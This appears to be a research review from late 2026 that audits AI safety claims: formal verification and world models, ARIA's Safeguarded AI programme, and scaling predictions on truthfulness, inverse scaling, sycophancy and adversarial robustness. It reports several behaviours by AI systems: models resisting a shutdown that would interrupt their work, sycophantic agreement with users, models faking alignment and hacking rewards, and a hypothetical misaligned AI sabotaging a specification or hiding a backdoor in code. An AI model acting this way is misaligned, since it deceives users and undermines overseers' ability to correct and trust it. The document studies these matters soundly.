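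Comparing a new program with an old one can make the specification easier to write. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca describes how Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, worked on a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. It fixed bugs and proved that a faster version did the same thing as the original. This is a sensible way to improve software that people already trust, but any mistake left in the original is also in the faster version. This method doesn't help with a new kind of AI system, which has no trusted original.

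As proofs become easier to produce, errors are more likely to come from the specification and the world model. Ammann writes that trust will concentrate in these two parts, and wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. AI could help write specifications, but a misaligned AI might leave out the condition that would have stopped it. Reviewers would then have to notice a missing line in a long technical document, so formal verification would again depend on people recognising sabotage.

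### When the world model is wrong

A proof can also fail people when the specification is exactly right. Suppose an AI designs a controller for a delivery drone that flies at 10 metres per second, and the specification says that the drone must never hit a wall. In the world model, the drone takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

10 × 0.1 + 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 11 metres

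The AI proves that a drone that starts braking 11 metres from a wall will never hit it. Somebody then attaches a heavy parcel, which reduces the drone's deceleration to 4 m/s². The drone now needs 13.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumed stronger braking than the drone can manage with the parcel.

A less capable designer might have started braking at 20 metres to be safe, which would have been enough even with the parcel. The more capable AI chose the shortest stopping distance the world model allowed, because shorter stops mean faster deliveries, and so removed the safety margin that would have hidden the error. The same thing happens when a model optimises against an imperfect reward model.

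A similar substitution already happens in research. In one problem set from the 2026 competition, tools must prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable. To make the problem manageable, the researchers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof applies to that network, and someone still has to show that the network is close enough to a real drone.

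Engineers can make the world model more cautious. For example, they could assume that the drone slows by anything from 3.5 to 5 metres per second every second, and prove that stopping from 15.3 metres is always safe. This protects the drone when it carries the parcel, but makes deliveries slower. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that people can check formally, and cites research in which such models come with a measurable error. Knowing that error could help engineers choose the range of braking rates.

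*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions don't by themselves make a world model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or later updates can still lead to unsafe decisions. Even if the model is accurate on average, an agent may steer towards the few situations in which it is wrong, because the agent's plans look better there than they are. Ammann therefore recommends monitoring the system while it runs. If a drone measured its own braking and noticed the effect of the parcel before it reached the wall, it could switch to a more cautious backup controller.

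### Dickson's critique

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson makes the general case against relying on world models. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete sets of rules that a computer could reason from. Even with such rules, a verifier would need very accurate data about the current state of the world, and nobody could collect enough of it to prove strong guarantees about an AI acting there.

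Biology may be the hardest case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one type of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since people don't know what much of human DNA does. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks developers who built only verified tools would lose to competitors who built generally capable AI.

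An older objection is that a guarantee might not last. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. A superhuman AI might itself make the discovery that leads to such a revision.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that the slow adoption of formal methods in the past was a poor guide to the future, because he expected that within a decade people would face much more powerful adversaries and AI would become much better at mathematics.

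The 2026 results show that Omohundro was right about the mathematics. But Dickson mainly objected that rules and measurements are missing, and better proofs don't supply them. His critique is weakest for software, because engineers design computers to follow exact rules, and much stronger for an AI that designs medicines or manages an economy. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would need guarantees for those systems too, since a proof that an AI's code has no security holes doesn't show that its medical advice is safe.

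### How ARIA changed its plans

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to test these ideas. Its first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* describes the original plan, which was to keep a powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI systems with mathematical guarantees for their intended uses. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the public only through a verified "gatekeeper".

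ARIA has since dropped or postponed much of that plan:

- In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised AI and moved the money to verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities the programme needed.
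- It later cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems, such as energy grids, and turned to cybersecurity.
- In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a revised plan. It says that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead.

By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals, summarised in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, also set aside £2–3 million for red teams. Red teaming is a good way to test the assumptions behind a proof, because if the proof is valid, a successful attack has to exploit something the specification or the world model left out.

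The change of plan is partly a sign of success, because AI became useful for writing proofs sooner than ARIA expected. But ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also acknowledges that rapid progress falsified a hypothesis behind the original plan, which was that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper provides little protection if people can use the same AI without going through it.

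The new focus on cybersecurity, where world models are most reliable, also postpones the hardest test, since the cancelled round would have tried them on physical systems. Some earlier projects continue, including one that models the supply of medicines, and Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. One of the open questions she lists for the programme is how well alignment methods will generalise to more capable AI, because the answer affects how much people can rely on AI to help with the work. ARIA's approach therefore still depends partly on the other alignment programmes.

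### Verdicts on formal verification

| Part | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Checking a given proof is no harder when a more capable AI wrote it | Held, as long as the checker is sound |
| Proof | AI makes proofs about mathematics and software cheap enough to use widely | Held within the tested range, up to late 2026 |
| Proof | Tools can prove important safety properties of the largest networks directly | Failed, with current tools |
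| Specification | People can state narrow security properties of software precisely | Held within the tested range |
| Specification | People can formally state what they want from a highly capable general AI | Untested |
| World model | Models of computers are accurate enough for verified software to withstand attack | Held within the tested range, against human red teams |
| World model | Models of the physical and social world stay accurate enough when a superhuman AI acts on them | Untested |

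## How older predictions about scale turned out

Each audit so far has covered one research programme. Researchers have also made broader predictions, some hopeful and some fearful, about what happens to AI systems as they grow, and several are now old enough to check.

### How to score a prediction

People tend to remember old predictions as bolder or vaguer than they were. To score one fairly, an auditor starts with its exact words, its date and the range of models it covered. The auditor then writes down what would have counted against the prediction, ideally before looking up what happened, and chooses from the same four verdicts as before. If someone predicted in 2021 that a method would fail on superhuman AI, that prediction is still untested, even if the method has worked on every chatbot since.

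Researchers may report that larger models do worse at a task without predicting how the next model will do, even if readers assume the trend will continue. That assumption is worth checking against later results because people plan around it, but the original measurements can still be right when the assumption turns out to be false.

### Are larger models less truthful?

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. They expected language models to learn the same misconceptions from human text, and larger models to learn them better. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a description of a mirror, while the largest gave the answer that you would have seven years of bad luck.

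GPT-3's truthfulness fell steadily with size. But Lin and colleagues counted "no comment" as a true answer, and the small models gave many answers that were true but told the reader nothing:

| GPT-3 parameters | True answers | Informative answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

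The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed among models above the smallest size. But uninformative answers don't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version.

Lin and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model five times the size of GPT-3 would do dramatically better, and expected larger gains from combining size with better prompts and fine-tuning. Later models did improve with fine-tuning and web search, but they differed from GPT-3 in several ways at once, so their results can't show whether the prediction about a fivefold increase in size was right.

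The downward trend didn't last. An appendix to the paper already showed three newer model families improving with size at the top of their range, though very slowly. Extending those results in a straight line predicted that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 95% for people. Lin and colleagues correctly expected faster progress. According to *The MASK Benchmark*, still larger models reversed the original trend, and most leading models had high scores on truthfulness benchmarks by 2025. But models that could answer correctly didn't always do so under pressure. None of the leading models shown in the same study was clearly honest in more than 46% of such cases.

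### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse with scale. Of the 99 entries, eleven won third prizes and none qualified for a higher one. The winning tasks were easy for people. In one, a model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct the mistake.

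McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- The model prefers text it has memorised to the instructions in the prompt.
- It imitates bad reasoning in its training data.
- It does an easier task that resembles the real one.
- The prompt contains examples that are correct but misleading.

The contest covered models with up to 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training compute. Performance still fell with size on only four of the 11 tasks. It fell and then rose again on six, and improved throughout on one. The researchers speculate that medium-sized models can do the easier, distracting task but can't ignore it. When they added one solved example to the prompt, performance no longer kept falling on any of the four tasks.

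The recovery was often partial. On several tasks the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, and some of the best scores were close to chance. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did in McKenzie and colleagues' test of prompt injection, where a model has to ignore instructions that appear later in its input.

By 2025 developers were also scaling up how long models reason before they answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning hardly worsened performance on the old contest tasks, so the researchers designed new ones. In one, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical puzzles, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distractions and no set reasoning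 length, DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30%. Other models stayed level or improved on some of the tasks. Inverse scaling therefore still occurs, but a task on which larger models do worse may not be one on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

### Sycophancy and shutdown

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, were more likely to agree with a user's stated opinions. RLHF didn't solve this and sometimes made it worse. RLHF also made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down.

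Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that sycophancy also rose with size in PaLM, by 19.8% between the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% at 540 billion. Versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions would agree that 1 + 1 = 956,446 if the user said so. Brief extra training on examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on the answer reduced sycophancy. In outside tests, OpenAI's base models, which had only learned to predict text, showed little sycophancy and no increase with size.

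More capable chat models were more sycophantic in the 2024 benchmark comparison in *Safetywashing*, but larger models were less sycophantic in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025). In the later paper, however, models trained as assistants gave in to a disagreeing user more readily than base models did.

The tests may disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five lines of open models through training. Every base model moved its answer towards a claim in the prompt. Base models largely did not drop an answer because the user objected, but every model that had been through later training did. The claim that larger models are more sycophantic has therefore failed as a general rule, while the warning that RLHF wouldn't cure sycophancy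 has held up.

Gema and colleagues reused Perez's questions about shutdown. When the models reasoned for longer, Claude Sonnet 4's willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%, while that of OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%. The researchers varied how long the models reasoned, so these results don't show whether the trend with model size continued.

Models' statements about shutdown may also differ from their behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which the three most capable of 13 models usually avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their work. Clearer instructions removed most or all of this behaviour. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) mentions a simple explanation, that a model can't finish its task once it is off. Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that a single study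 with no serious harm at stake is weak evidence about a catastrophe. That seems right. The study is also weak evidence about the effect of size, because the three models differed from the others in more than capability.

### "Blessings of scale"

Optimists have made general claims too. One online comment, apparently from 2023, listed "blessings of scale", meaning alignment methods that had worked well as models grew, including RLHF, adversarial training, careful prompting and steering a model by changing its activations. The commenter expected models to keep getting easier to align with scale, at least until they became deceptive.

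Some of the PaLM results support this. The extra training against sycophancy worked on the larger models, but the smallest one still agreed with every false sum. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning generally helped models with at least 8 billion parameters. But a list of practical methods leaves out most failures, because developers drop methods that stop working. The claim also excludes deceptive models, which worry people most.

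A more careful test of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks designed to fool it, comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). The researchers attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack nearly always fooled the smallest model but fooled a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

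Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, though the training took more compute overall. Attackers still had the advantage at every model size compared, because each time the defender doubled its compute, an attacker needed less than twice as much to keep the same success rate. If the attacker needed 1.41 times as much, a made-up figure, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times its original compute and the attacker only about 32 times.

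The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues. This prediction remains untested. Even after training against an attack at the end of the prompt, models of every size stayed vulnerable when it moved to the beginning.

### Hubinger's three probabilities

Evan Hubinger put no dates on his early-2024 estimates for three catastrophic problems, and a single outcome can't show that a 20% forecast was wrong. Checking the reasoning behind each estimate is more useful than comparing the estimates with outcomes.

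His only revision is modest, from 5–10% to 1–5% for pre-training. Moving from the midpoint of the old range (7.5%) to the midpoint of the new one (3%) means treating the evidence as about 2.6 times more likely if pre-training is safe than if it isn't. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he explains that he already thought this threat unlikely because of an argument he and his coauthors made in early 2023. They argued that a model trained only to predict text should remain a predictor, and that argument has held so far.

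Misaligned characters have appeared since he made his estimates. Some models have pretended to be aligned, and some that learned to hack rewards went on to misbehave much more broadly. These cases show that the mechanism is real, but his forecast was about catastrophe. As of November 2025, developers had done too little long-horizon training to test the remaining estimate.

### "Will predictably break down"

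Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that RLHF "will predictably break down as AI systems get smarter". He reasoned that raters have to understand what they are rating. If a superhuman AI wrote a million lines of code in a language it had invented, they couldn't tell whether the code contained a backdoor.

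Aschenbrenner's main prediction was that RLHF would stop working once raters can't judge the output. Nobody has refuted this by showing that RLHF still works in that situation, so the prediction is untested. He also expected the problem to become a major issue "very soon", even for ordinary products, and this was too early. In 2025 the newsletter Interconnects still described RLHF and related methods as "absolutely central to current models". That November, Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work, and that when they needed AI help, it was only because there was so much to read.

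In April 2025, users recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, so it wasn't the breakdown that Aschenbrenner described. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the testers' instructions covered tone and style but didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI's mathematical proofs of October 2026 come closer to that breakdown, since hardly anyone could follow them at first. But a proof checker can judge a formal proof without human ratings, so work that has no such checker will be a better test of his prediction.

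### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told Daniel Filan that the team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027. A year before Aschenbrenner's essay, he also agreed with the common view that RLHF wouldn't scale to superintelligence.

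Although this was a goal rather than a forecast, it has a deadline. Leike also roughly described success as a solution that many people outside the team would believe in, with much stronger support than a set of experiments.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever had left. Leike has continued with a similar plan at Anthropic, and wrote in January 2026 that alignment was still unsolved. About half a year remains before the team's deadline, and success by then looks very unlikely. The team lasted about ten months, so its end is weak evidence about whether the technical plan could have worked. The disbanding shows that a research forecast can fail because the institution behind it changes course.

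### The scores

| Prediction | Made | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models will keep getting less truthful | 2021 | Failed |
| A GPT-3 five times larger won't be dramatically more truthful | 2021 | Untested, because later models changed in other ways too |
| Fine-tuning will make models more truthful | 2021 | Held within the tested range |
| Performance on the contest tasks will keep falling with size | 2022 | Failed on seven of 11 tasks |
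| Larger models are more sycophantic | 2022 | Failed as a general rule |
| RLHF won't cure sycophancy | 2022 | Held within the tested range |
| Practical alignment methods keep working as models grow | About 2023 | Held within the tested range for many methods, with deceptive models excluded |
| OpenAI will solve superintelligence alignment in four years | 2023 | Untested until mid-2027, but very unlikely |
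| Hubinger: 5–10% for catastrophe from pre-training | 2024 | Untested as a probability, though his reason for a low number has held so far |
| Hubinger: 10–15% from misaligned characters | 2024 | Untested, though milder cases have appeared |
| Hubinger: 20–25% from long-horizon training | 2024 | Untested as of November 2025 |
| Aschenbrenner: RLHF will break down on superhuman AI | 2024 | Untested |
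| Aschenbrenner: this will "very soon" affect ordinary products | 2024 | Failed, if "very soon" means by late 2025 |
| Defence will become cheaper than attack in large enough models | 2024 | Untested |

### What the lasting predictions had in common

Most of the predictions that clearly failed had extended a trend in model size. Developers were also changing the training data, fine-tuning and prompts, and these changes often mattered more than size, so anyone who treated size as the cause was likely to be wrong about the next model.

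Predictions based on a mechanism did somewhat better. People like agreement, so it makes sense that training on their approval didn't cure sycophancy. But identifying a mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Lin and colleagues were probably right that models learn misconceptions from human text, but larger models also learned more about which claims are misconceptions.

A fitted curve can also succeed if someone tests it outside the range of data used to fit it. The best-of-n formula for overoptimisation passed such a test, but Anthropic's 2023 expectation that sparse autoencoders faced mainly an engineering problem did not hold for larger models.

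These cases don't show whether optimists or pessimists are better forecasters. The most serious warnings concern models that don't exist yet, and the most successful optimistic claim doesn't cover deceptive models. The sample is also small and biased towards memorable predictions.
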